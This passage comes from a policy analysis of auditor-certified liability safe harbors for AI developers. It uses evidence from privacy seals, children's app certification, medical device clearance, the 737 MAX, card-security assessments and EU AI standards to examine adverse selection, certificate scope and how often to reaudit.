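| Certified if it rejects two thirds of bad applicants | 90 | 10 | 10% |
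| Certified if it rejects nine tenths of bad applicants | 90 | 3 | 3% |

The auditor has to reject two thirds of the bad applicants for certified firms to be as good as the average firm. If it rejects fewer, a customer would do better to pick a firm at random than to choose a certified one.

If bad firms are k times as likely as good ones to apply for certification, and the auditor never rejects a good firm, it must reject at least 1 − 1/k of the bad applicants. Otherwise bad firms will be more common among certified firms than in the industry as a whole. The minimum is half of the bad applicants if k is 2 and four fifths if k is 5. It doesn't depend on how many bad firms are in the industry.

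The lenient auditor in the earlier comparison of failure rates, which finds and reports only 30 percent of serious defects, would certify 21 bad firms along with the 90 good ones. About 19 percent of its certified firms would be bad, nearly twice the average. If the law then presumed that certified firms had taken reasonable care, the presumption would favor a group that deserved it less than firms in general.

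### Seals on websites

In the late 1990s, websites began displaying seals from private organizations that certified the sites' privacy practices. The best known in the United States were TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a program of the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

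Edelman tested whether sites with these seals were safer than others, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave a different email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-up advertisements and links to other bad sites. Edelman compared the ratings with the seal programs' membership lists for about half a million of the most visited sites.

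| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. One certified site, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an email address that testers gave it received 485 messages a week. On these figures, TRUSTe would have had to turn away about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites it certified to bring their share down to the level among uncertified sites.

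TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. By Edelman's count, it had revoked two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 had led it to require a change at a member site. TRUSTe also told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

BBBOnLine vetted applicants more strictly, requiring each to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. Only three of its certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, but with so few sites the difference could be chance. The stricter process also limited the program's size. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the program to new applicants, apparently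 because so few sites had chosen to take part.

TRUSTe objected to the comparison, saying that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its program and that a third had been on its customer list by mistake. The privacy objection is fair, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. In his paper, Edelman replied to this kind of objection by arguing that consumers treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

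Edelman also repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, because TRUSTe's members might have done worse just by running complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than a simple page can. Sites with the TRUSTe seal still did significantly worse. The size of the gap is less certain, because his separate count of TRUSTe's whole membership list in January 2006 found 3.4 percent untrustworthy, not 5.4 percent.

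Edelman couldn't fully separate adverse selection from other causes, because he knew which sites held a seal but not which had applied. Some may have behaved well until they got the seal. But the share of untrustworthy members rose over time, which fits adverse selection. It went from none of the 28 members in January 1998 to about 2 percent by 2001 and 3.4 percent in 2006. Edelman judged early members by their later behavior, so the trend holds only if their behavior didn't change much. He suggests that reputable companies started the program to head off regulation, and that less reputable ones joined once consumers had learned to trust the seal.

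Edelman thinks worthless privacy seals kept their appeal because some consumers were slow to learn and others were new to the internet. Otherwise, consumers would eventually have learned to ignore the seals, and sites would have stopped paying for them. A safe harbor certificate could survive without naive customers because it would keep its legal value, as credit ratings did.

### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

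The FTC accused TRUSTe in November 2014 of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every member each year, but according to the complaint it skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also concerned TRUSTe's claim to be a nonprofit, which the company had let websites keep repeating after it became a for-profit business in 2008 (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

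TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive said the company regretted not living up to its own standards. The settlement was less than $200 for each skipped check, while Edelman reported that a site could pay up to $7,999 a year for certification. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status.

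The case concerned TRUSTe's promises to consumers, and the FTC didn't have to show that any of the unchecked sites had misused personal data. An AI auditor that promised little could avoid this kind of liability even if its audits were no more thorough. Skipping later checks also weakens a strict entry test, since a developer that was careful when it applied can then cut costs and keep its certificate.

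### Children's privacy

TRUSTe also ran a program whose certificates had legal force. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's personal information. The act also requires the FTC to give companies incentives to regulate themselves. Under the current federal rule (eCFR, *Safe harbor programs*), a company that follows the guidelines of an FTC-approved program counts as complying with most of the FTC's requirements.

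The protection therefore depends on whether the company follows the guidelines, and the FTC can still act against a member that breaks them. Before deciding to investigate or sue, the FTC must consider the member's history in the program, whether it has fixed the problem, and whether the program has disciplined it. Membership thus gives some protection even to a company that has broken the rules, but much less than the March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given a certified developer.

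To win approval, a program must show that its guidelines protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule. It must review each member at least once a year and have a way to discipline those that fall short, such as reporting them publicly or referring repeat offenders to the FTC. It must also explain its business model and the technology it uses for assessments. The FTC invites public comment, decides within 180 days, and can later revoke approval.

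Few companies have joined COPPA's safe harbor programs. TRUSTe's chief executive said in 2017 that TRUSTe had certified only 20 companies under COPPA. The consumer group Public Knowledge (2024) told the FTC that the safe harbor was not effective, citing low participation and the conflicts of interest created when companies pay the programs that oversee them. The low participation gives some support to Ball's worry that developers won't join a scheme for a modest reward. A company has even less reason to pay for protection if it doubts the FTC will ever investigate it.

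### What researchers found in certified apps

*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes et al., 2018) tested 5,855 free Android apps for children. Software tapped and swiped through each app at random while the researchers recorded what the app sent over the internet. They then looked separately at 237 apps from companies certified under COPPA's safe harbor.

Twenty-four of the certified apps (10.1 percent) sent out location or contact information without a parent's consent, compared with 4.8 percent of apps in the full set. The certifying programs differed widely.

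| Program | Certified apps tested | Sent location or contact data without consent |
|---|---|---|
| CARU | 66 | 1 (2%) |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 (12%) |
| ESRB | 43 | 1 (2%) |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 (10%) |
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Aristotle | 1 | 0 |

Apps certified by TRUSTe account for much of the bad result. Without them, the share falls to 6.6 percent. Apps certified by CARU and ESRB did better than children's apps in general. All of these certificates had the same legal effect.

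The figures for individual programs are uncertain. TRUSTe's 24 apps came from only seven companies, so one company's practices could affect several apps. The higher rate among certified apps also came mostly from one kind of data, the identity of the Wi-Fi router a phone was using, which can reveal where a child is. Certified apps sent GPS location and email addresses about as often as the others.

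Reyes and colleagues call these "potential" violations because COPPA has exemptions that their software could not recognize. Only two of the seven programs published lists of certified apps, so the researchers had to search the web for companies that displayed a seal or mentioned one in their privacy policies. They conclude that certified apps were not appreciably better than the rest and may have been worse. As with Edelman's websites, the cause could be that worse companies applied, that the programs missed their defects, or that companies became careless after certification.

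### The removal of Aristotle and the 2025 amendments

The FTC did not remove any programs in the safe harbor's first two decades. In early 2021, it warned Aristotle International, which it had approved in 2012, that the company might not be monitoring its members well enough. Aristotle's answer did not satisfy the agency, and staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, and the FTC announced in August that companies that had paid Aristotle could no longer receive favorable treatment. The acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organizations that police them.

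Aristotle's members lost their protection because of Aristotle's failings as a certifier, as certified companies would under Ball's plan for AI. The episode shows that a regulator will sometimes remove protection for this reason, though Aristotle's program withdrew before the FTC had to vote on revocation. The app study would not have pointed to Aristotle, because the researchers could find only one app it had certified.

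The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened supervision of safe harbor programs. By July 2025, each program had to publish a list of its members and the websites and services it had certified, and it must update the list every six months. Its yearly report to the FTC must name current members and any that have left, describe the program's business model, and include consumer complaints and each disciplinary action it has taken. Its annual reviews of members must cover data security as well as privacy practices. From 2028 the programs must also report every three years on the technology and methods they use to assess members.

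The programs warned that these duties could drive members away. kidSAFE said that reviewing security was beyond the programs' competence and would force them to raise fees significantly. ESRB objected to reporting every correction a member made, because companies might then refuse to join. The FTC kept the security review but agreed that a program would not have to report a problem if the member fixed it promptly and was not formally disciplined.

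One commenter wanted the programs to publish their assessments, so that parents could compare them and companies would have a reason to join the most protective program. The FTC refused, saying that the assessments might contain confidential information and that publishing them could discourage programs from identifying problems or recommending better practices. It also decided against new rules on conflicts of interest because it expected the extra reports to help it watch for them.

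The amendments would make the app study much easier to repeat, because researchers could start from complete lists of certified services. The amendments would still not reveal which companies had applied and failed. The yearly report covers members and former members, but the rule does not require a program to name applicants it turned away, so a rejected company can try another program without the FTC learning of the rejection.

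### False claims of membership

Some companies claim to hold a certificate they never applied for. From 2000 to 2015, an arrangement called Safe Harbor let American companies receive personal data from the European Union, whose law otherwise restricted such transfers. To take part, a company declared to the US Department of Commerce each year that it followed a set of privacy principles. It did not need an outside audit, although many members used seal programs such as TRUSTe to handle complaints.

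*Safe Harbor Fact or Fiction*, a 2008 study by the consulting firm Galexia, checked the department's list. The list had 1,597 entries but only 1,109 current members, and just 348 organizations met the most basic requirements. Many organizations had no public privacy policy, or had one that never mentioned Safe Harbor.

Chris Connolly, who led that work, also counted organizations that falsely claimed to be Safe Harbor members. In *EU/US Safe Harbor* (2013), he told the European Parliament that their number had risen from 208 in 2008 to 331 in 2010 and 427 in 2013, when one in seven public claims of membership was false. More than a quarter of these organizations were linked to a seal program. The European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013) put the share of false claims lower, at about 10 percent. Some false claims came from former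 members that had failed to renew, so not all were deliberate lies. Membership grew about eightfold between 2004 and 2013, which may explain part of the rise in false claims.

Enforcement was light for most of this period. The FTC acted against six companies over false claims in 2009, but Connolly complained that they were small and received no real sanction. The FTC settled with twelve more in January 2014, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* (2014). The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement in October 2015 because of American intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' communications rather than weak enforcement, according to *European Parliamentarians React Positively to ECJ Invalidation of U.S. Safe Harbour* (2015).

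Falsely claiming to be certified would probably do an AI developer little good in a lawsuit, because the other side could check whether its certificate was valid. The claim could still mislead customers, who rarely check. A public register that gives each certificate's date and scope would help both customers and opposing parties in lawsuits, provided someone keeps it current and punishes false claims.

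### Which AI developers would value protection most

Liability protection is worth most to a developer that expects to pay damages. In the earlier model of care, full protection was worth four times as much to a developer able to pay in full as to one with assets of 30. It was worth nothing to a developer with almost no assets. The poorest developers, which have the least reason to be careful, would therefore tend to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

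Among developers that can pay, the value of protection rises with the danger of the product. Suppose an audit costs 2. A company whose software summarizes meetings might expect damages of 0.1 and would not seek an audit. A company that sells a companion chatbot to teenagers might expect damages of 5 and would apply. The second company may be just as careful as the first, but its product is riskier.

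Auditors can prevent more harm by examining the chatbot than the meeting software, so a legislature may want the chatbot's developer to apply for certification. Attracting dangerous products becomes a problem if the auditor certifies them without finding their defects.

The worst applicant would be a developer that knows of a serious defect and expects the auditor to miss it. A self-driving company whose tests show that its cars miss pedestrians at dusk would value legal protection more than a competitor whose system works well at any hour. A demanding audit makes applying less attractive to the company with the defect, because it would have to open its records and might create new evidence against itself.

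Careful developers also have reasons to apply. Passing costs them less, and some want to show customers or insurers that they are safe. If these reasons outweigh the ones that attract less careful developers, applicants could be safer than average even before the auditor rejects anyone. The evidence from privacy seals and children's apps is a reason not to assume this, but it comes from industries where certification brought little or no legal reward. A generous safe harbor would give developers with more to hide a stronger reason to apply than any of those companies had.

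### Changing who applies

When audits are mandatory, developers cannot choose whether to apply. If all 1,000 firms in the example had to undergo an audit, even an auditor that rejected only 30 percent of the bad ones would certify 900 good firms and 70 bad ones. About 7 percent of certified firms would then be bad, compared with 19 percent under the voluntary scheme. The share falls because a larger proportion of the audited firms are good, even though the auditor is no more rigorous. Illinois requires audits of the largest frontier developers, but a law that covers only large companies leaves out the small ones that could not pay for the harm they caused.

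Stricter entry checks can discourage bad applicants as well as reject them. If protection is worth 10 to a bad developer and an audit costs 2, the developer should stay away once its chance of being caught exceeds 80 percent. But the check has to test for the defect. The European Commission reports that the US Department of Commerce turned away 6 percent of first-time applicants to Safe Harbor in 2010 and 12 percent in 2013, after European officials had pressed for closer scrutiny. Over the same period, first-time applicants rose from 513 to 605. The department read privacy policies but did not examine what companies did with data, so a company could pass by improving its wording.

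Publishing refusals would give developers more to lose by failing. If a public refusal meant a combined loss of 8 in sales and reputation, the bad developer in the example would not apply for certification once its chance of being caught exceeded 44 percent, so a much weaker audit would deter it.

Publicizing refusals may also deter good developers, because auditors sometimes refuse them by mistake. Suppose protection is worth only 3 to a good developer and the auditor wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. The developer expects to gain 0.7 by applying if refusals are secret, but to lose 0.1 if they are public, so it doesn't apply. Public refusals could therefore lower the average quality of certified developers if auditors often refuse good systems but rarely detect bad ones.

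Auditors might also hesitate to refuse to certify a paying client if the refusal would publicly damage the client, much as the FTC feared that published assessments would discourage programs from identifying problems. One compromise is to give the developer time to repair the defect and publish the refusal only if the developer fails again or withdraws. In the meantime, the auditor could report the first result to the supervisor and to any other auditor the developer approaches, so that the developer could not hide the failure by switching auditors.

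## Product safety certification: what is covered and for how long

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can issue a certificate that protects a developer from liability for harms nobody examined. A certificate is based on a particular standard, a particular use, and the product as it was on the day of the audit. Legal protection can extend beyond the audit in all three respects, as it has in older industries.

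### An old standard and a new hazard

Most medical devices that the FDA reviews before sale reach the market through clearance, the process at issue in *Lohr*, in which the agency compares a new device with an older one (the predicate). The manufacturer usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. The predicate may itself have been cleared the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a device from before 1976 that the agency never reviewed.

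Small differences compound along such a chain. If each new device fails 5 percent more often than its predicate, a gap too small for most tests to detect, the failure rate after ten steps is 63 percent higher than the original device's.

In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, without requiring a clinical trial. Its metal ball turned in a metal cup, and the joint could shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In British registry data, roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL's clearance back through 95 earlier devices in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

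At the FDA's request, an Institute of Medicine committee examined the clearance process. It concluded in 2011 that clearance could not reliably screen devices for safety, because the law mainly required a comparison with an earlier device. The committee recommended a new system but stressed that it was not calling devices already on the market unsafe. That same year, Diana Zuckerman and colleagues found that 80 of the 113 devices recalled for the most serious risks between 2005 and 2009 had come through clearance. Most devices on the market had also come through clearance, which makes that proportion less alarming.

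The FDA kept the clearance process, but in 2016 it began requiring full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, eleven years after it cleared the ASR XL. In the meantime, patients could still sue under *Lohr*, and Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of claims.

A safe harbor for AI could create a similar chain if auditors certified each new model for doing as well as the last one on the same tests. Tests written for chatbots might show that a new model gives no more dangerous advice than its predecessor without covering its new ability to send money.

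### A narrow review and a wider use

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed MCAS for unusual turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds in 2016. At low speeds, one faulty sensor could set it off, and it could move the stabilizer on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

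The FAA may appoint a manufacturer's own employees to do certification work on its behalf. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The inspector general also found that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

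In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS soon after takeoff on two flights, and 346 people died. An international panel of aviation authorities reported later in 2019 that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents. A House committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

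Delegation left fewer people outside Boeing who could notice that its documents described a milder system than the one it was building. But delegation doesn't fully explain the failure, because an outside auditor who relied on those documents might have approved the same aircraft. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems, and restricted delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

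An AI developer could have an agent certified with a setting that makes it ask a person before every payment, then sell the agent to customers who switch the setting off. The certificate would accurately describe a configuration that few customers use. To prevent this, an auditor has to state the conditions under which its findings hold, including the agent's tools, its permissions and how closely a person supervises it. The law then has to limit the safe harbor to those conditions.

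### A certificate that describes one day

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. Larger businesses generally hire an approved assessor each year to report on whether they meet it.

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops and restaurants, passed its card-security assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed a breach in which intruders had taken data from more than 100 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March and restored it after a new assessment that spring. The supermarket chain Hannaford passed in February 2008 while malware was already copying its customers' card numbers. Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing data from 40 million cards.

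Visa's chief risk officer said in 2009 that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach. One explanation is that security decays between assessments, as staff add a server or forget an update. Verizon reported that only about 28 percent of the organizations it assessed in 2019 had kept every required control in place. At that rate, most companies that had never suffered a breach would also have failed a close inspection, so finding a violation after a breach is weak evidence that the violation let the intruders in. At Hannaford, the assessor had apparently missed a breach already under way.

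Visa's rules included a safe harbor that protected a company from fines after a breach only if a forensic investigation found that the company had been in full compliance when the breach happened. Under such a rule, a breach automatically triggers a second check of compliance, so a certificate from a lenient assessor offers little protection. But if investigators can nearly always find something wrong, a certificate from a strict assessor offers little protection either.

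Washington State chose almost the opposite rule in 2010. Its law can require large businesses to reimburse banks for replacing cards after a breach, but it exempts a business that passed an annual assessment within the previous year. Nobody can revoke the assessment for this purpose, so the business can count on the exemption even if its security fails a week after the assessment.

An AI law could take a middle course by removing protection only when the defect that caused the harm violated the standard. The developer of the self-driving application would then lose its protection for failing to detect pedestrians at dusk, but not for an unrelated gap in its paperwork.

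### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier whose mark now appears on products from lamps to fire doors, began with money from insurers, who had to pay for fire damage. In the 1890s they worried that new electrical equipment would cause fires, and they sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago world's fair of 1893. The next year he used their money to set up the small testing laboratory that became UL.

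Manufacturers later began paying for the testing, which gave UL the same conflict of interest as other certifiers paid by their clients. Partly in response, UL keeps checking products after it approves them. Its inspectors visit factories unannounced, usually several times a year, to see whether the goods on the production line still match the sample UL tested. A manufacturer that changes the design can lose the right to use the UL mark. The mark has legal value because some electrical codes and workplace rules require certified equipment, but it doesn't generally protect a manufacturer from lawsuits.

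There is little direct evidence of how many fires UL has prevented. Deaths in American home fires fell from about 5,200 in 1980 to about 2,600 in 2020, but people also smoked less and installed smoke alarms during those years. A more focused comparison comes from New York City, which began requiring electric bicycles and scooters sold there to meet UL standards in September 2023. According to the city's fire department, deaths in fires caused by lithium-ion batteries fell from 18 in 2023 to 6 in 2024. The number of these fires rose from 268 to 277, although more of them started outdoors. The city was also educating riders and inspecting bicycle shops, and many older batteries remained in use, so certification can explain only part of the decline in deaths.

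UL's standards can also lag behind hazards. Self-balancing scooters sold as "hoverboards" were already catching fire in 2015, but UL didn't offer certification of their electrical systems until early 2016. That was still faster than the FDA, which took eleven years to demand more evidence about metal hips. But battery fires are obvious, and UL's engineers already knew how to test for the hazard. Some AI harms, such as a model's gradual effect on a lonely user, are much harder to recognize.

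### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union is trying to write standards for AI before the related legal duties begin. Companies that follow an officially cited standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The European Commission first lists the legal requirements that need a standard. Experts in a joint committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC then draft the standards. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), an annex links each standard to particular provisions of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check that annex. National standards bodies comment on the draft in a public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote on the final text. The Commission then reviews the substance of the published standard before deciding whether to cite it, according to its *General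 FAQ*.

The committee's choices can determine how much safety the law requires in practice, so its membership matters. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that a complainant had pressed the Commission about the committee's transparency and range of experts, and that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in November 2026.

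By late 2026 the committee had completed one of the seven main standards for high-risk systems.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted July 2026, legal effect from October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In public enquiry from May 2026, publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working draft in early 2026 |
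| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | Working draft in early 2026 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert (2026), and those for the cybersecurity standard from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the other drafts, some of which may have advanced since. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards from the same committee, but these include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

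EN 18286, the one finished standard, covers how a company organizes its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, which helps mainly with Article 17 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's request for standards, the presumption of conformity covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A company that follows EN 18286 can therefore show that it has a procedure for testing a hiring tool, but it gains no presumption that the tool is accurate.

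Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the deadline for the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, the month the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Lawmakers then postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delayed standards as one reason.

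The postponement makes standards more likely to be ready before companies need them. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and moves at the same pace, companies will have seven or eight months to apply it before the first duties begin. However, a standard finished in a hurry may leave its hardest questions for later. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies will skip the formal vote on delayed drafts that receive a positive response in the public enquiry, and will deal with any comments in the next version. A standard could therefore gain legal force before its writers have answered known objections.

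Nannini and colleagues found this kind of lag in the cybersecurity draft. Researchers have classified the main attacks on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software), but their work came after the drafting cycle and was missing from the January 2026 text. The standards do cover agents to some extent, because the risk management draft requires developers to consider a system's autonomy. But a developer could follow the first cybersecurity standard and still be vulnerable to attacks that specialists already understood when the standard came out.

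### Which systems need an outside assessor

Notified bodies are outside assessors approved under European law. Whether a developer needs one depends on what its system does and, for biometric systems, on whether the developer has followed the standards.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and other listed stand-alone uses, except biometrics | The developer |
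| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow cited standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

If a full set of standards existed, a face recognition company that followed them would therefore gain the presumption and could also stop paying for an outside assessment. An American safe harbor, by contrast, rewards a developer for submitting to an audit. Dropping the outside assessment is reasonable if the standards are precise, but if they are vague, the company decides for itself whether it has followed them, and no outsider checks that decision where the standards give the least guidance.

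Self-driving cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules. The general-purpose models behind chatbots also have their own rules, which don't require certification by a notified body.

A notified body's certificate under the AI Act lasts at most four years for a stand-alone system and five for AI in a product, and the body must reassess the system to extend the certificate. A developer's own assessment has no fixed expiry date. In both cases, the developer needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

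### One agent and three updates

Suppose the email agent from Ball's plan gets an auditor's certification for writing and sending office messages. In March the developer trains it further on drafts that customers have corrected. In June it adds a tool that lets the agent pay invoices. In September a hospital begins using the agent to decide which patients' messages are urgent.

The March update doesn't change the agent's purpose or tools, but further training can alter a model's behavior even on subjects that weren't in the new data, and the only way to find out whether it has is to test the model again. In June the model may be identical, but a mistake that used to produce an embarrassing email can now empty an account. In September the developer has changed nothing, but a one-day delay that would be harmless in most offices could kill a patient.

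The laws and bills treat these changes differently.

| Law or draft | Scope and duration | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March and May 2025 | Each certifying body proposes its own | The body proposes thresholds for updates that need a new certificate |
| SB 813, January 2026 | Each IVO proposes its own | The same, plus disclosure and monitoring of risks from later training or modification |
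| SB 813, June 2026 | Each published standard names the type of system it covers | Advanced standards address whether a system needs monitoring or reassessment |
| SB 813, enacted | No rule | No rule |
| Connecticut, section 33 | The state approves the scope | The verification body reassesses and, if necessary, suspends |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose, with a limit of four or five years for outside certificates | New assessment after a substantial modification |

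The early California drafts left the hardest decision, which updates require another audit, to the certifying bodies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the Attorney General could not modify a body's plan, though the state could still refuse to designate the body. Bodies competing for clients would have had a reason to set thresholds that few updates would reach. With such a threshold, the developer of the email agent would have kept its near-immunity under the March 2025 version after the invoice tool was added. The committee warned that no certification process could foresee all the risks of systems that keep evolving.

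California's January 2026 draft, which CalMatters reproduces with the bill's other versions, had the most thorough rules on updates, although by then the certificate offered no legal protection. The draft required an IVO to plan how developers would tell it about new risks, how it would monitor modified systems, and how it would revoke a certificate if a developer didn't make required corrections in time.

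The enacted law makes the fact of an audit relevant evidence but sets no limit on the audit's age or the version it covered. Under the text on GovBuddy, a developer could cite a 2028 audit in a 2031 lawsuit over a heavily modified system. If the injured person's lawyers could discover what had changed, they could ask the jury to give the old audit little weight.

Section 33 of Connecticut's act dealt with the problem more directly. It required each verification body to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including one to its training data, deployment context or intended use. The March update would qualify if the new data were material. New tools weren't on the list, but the list was only illustrative, and paying invoices is arguably a new use.

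The hospital case is difficult because the duty to reassess arose when a participant in the program made the change, but here the hospital made it. An injured patient would still benefit from the limit to state-approved harms if the verification covered only fraud by email. The provisions that replaced section 33 may treat this case differently.

Under another section of the same act, courts in certain discrimination cases over automated hiring tools may consider the quality, "recency and scope" of an employer's tests for bias, the results, and the employer's response to them. California could improve its rule simply by listing the same factors for AI audits.

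European law would put some of the responsibility on the hospital, because a customer that turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that sorts emergency patients can become subject to the developer's legal duties. The EU also lets the developer of a high-risk system describe planned changes in the first assessment so that those changes don't require another one. The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Such plans suit routine retraining with known tests and limits, but they are less useful for abilities that nobody anticipated.

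Agents can also change without a deliberate update, by storing memories and adapting to the results of their actions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways its developer can't trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. Under an American safe harbor, such an agent might still hold a valid certificate, because no single event would have triggered a new audit.

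### The cost of certifying again

More frequent audits are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, a system develops a new serious defect every two years on average, and each defect does $16 million of harm a year until an auditor finds it. If audits catch every defect, a defect lasts on average for half the time between audits.

| Time between audits | Yearly cost of audits | Expected yearly harm | Total |
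|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $12 million | $0.3 million | $12.3 million |
| 3 months | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 6 months | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| 1 year | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| 2 years | $0.5 million | $8 million | $8.5 million |

An audit every six months has the lowest total cost. In general, the best interval is the square root of 2c/(λh), where c is the cost of an audit, λ is the number of new defects a year, and h is the yearly harm from each. If the audit cost four times as much, the best interval would double to a year.

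If each audit found only half of the defects, defects would last three times as long on average, and the best interval between audits would shrink to about three and a half months. This holds only if each audit has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. An auditor that repeats the same tests will miss the same defects every time, so more frequent audits will raise costs without improving safety. Better tests may then be a better use of money than more audits.

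A fully protected developer would wait much longer than six months between audits, because it pays for the audits but not for the harm. The law or the supervisor therefore has to set the interval. A fixed schedule also works poorly when updates introduce most defects. For example, an annual audit in January would leave the email agent's invoice tool unexamined for half a year.

Requiring a full audit after every update gives developers a reason to avoid changes or to describe them as small. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, so it had a strong reason to present the aircraft as nearly the same as the older 737. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. An AI developer might similarly delay an urgent security fix if installing the fix would suspend the developer's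 legal protection for two months.

Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that repeated full evaluations can cost too much, and they divide the work into three levels. The developer would monitor some properties continuously, run structured tests at regular intervals, and seek a formal reassessment only when a change affected the system's purpose, risks or expected performance. The developer would write down in advance how to decide which changes count. For the email agent, the March training might need only the regular tests, while the invoice tool would need a formal reassessment before release.

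A safe harbor could follow the same division. The certificate would identify the exact version, tools and uses that the auditor examined, and protection would extend to a later version only after the checks appropriate to the change. A version with an urgent repair could stay protected for a short period, perhaps thirty days, if the developer told the auditor at once and added no new abilities. The developer would also have to record every change and, in a lawsuit, prove that the certificate covered the version that caused the harm, since an injured person has no way of knowing which version was running at the time.

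## What an auditor loses when it certifies a harmful system

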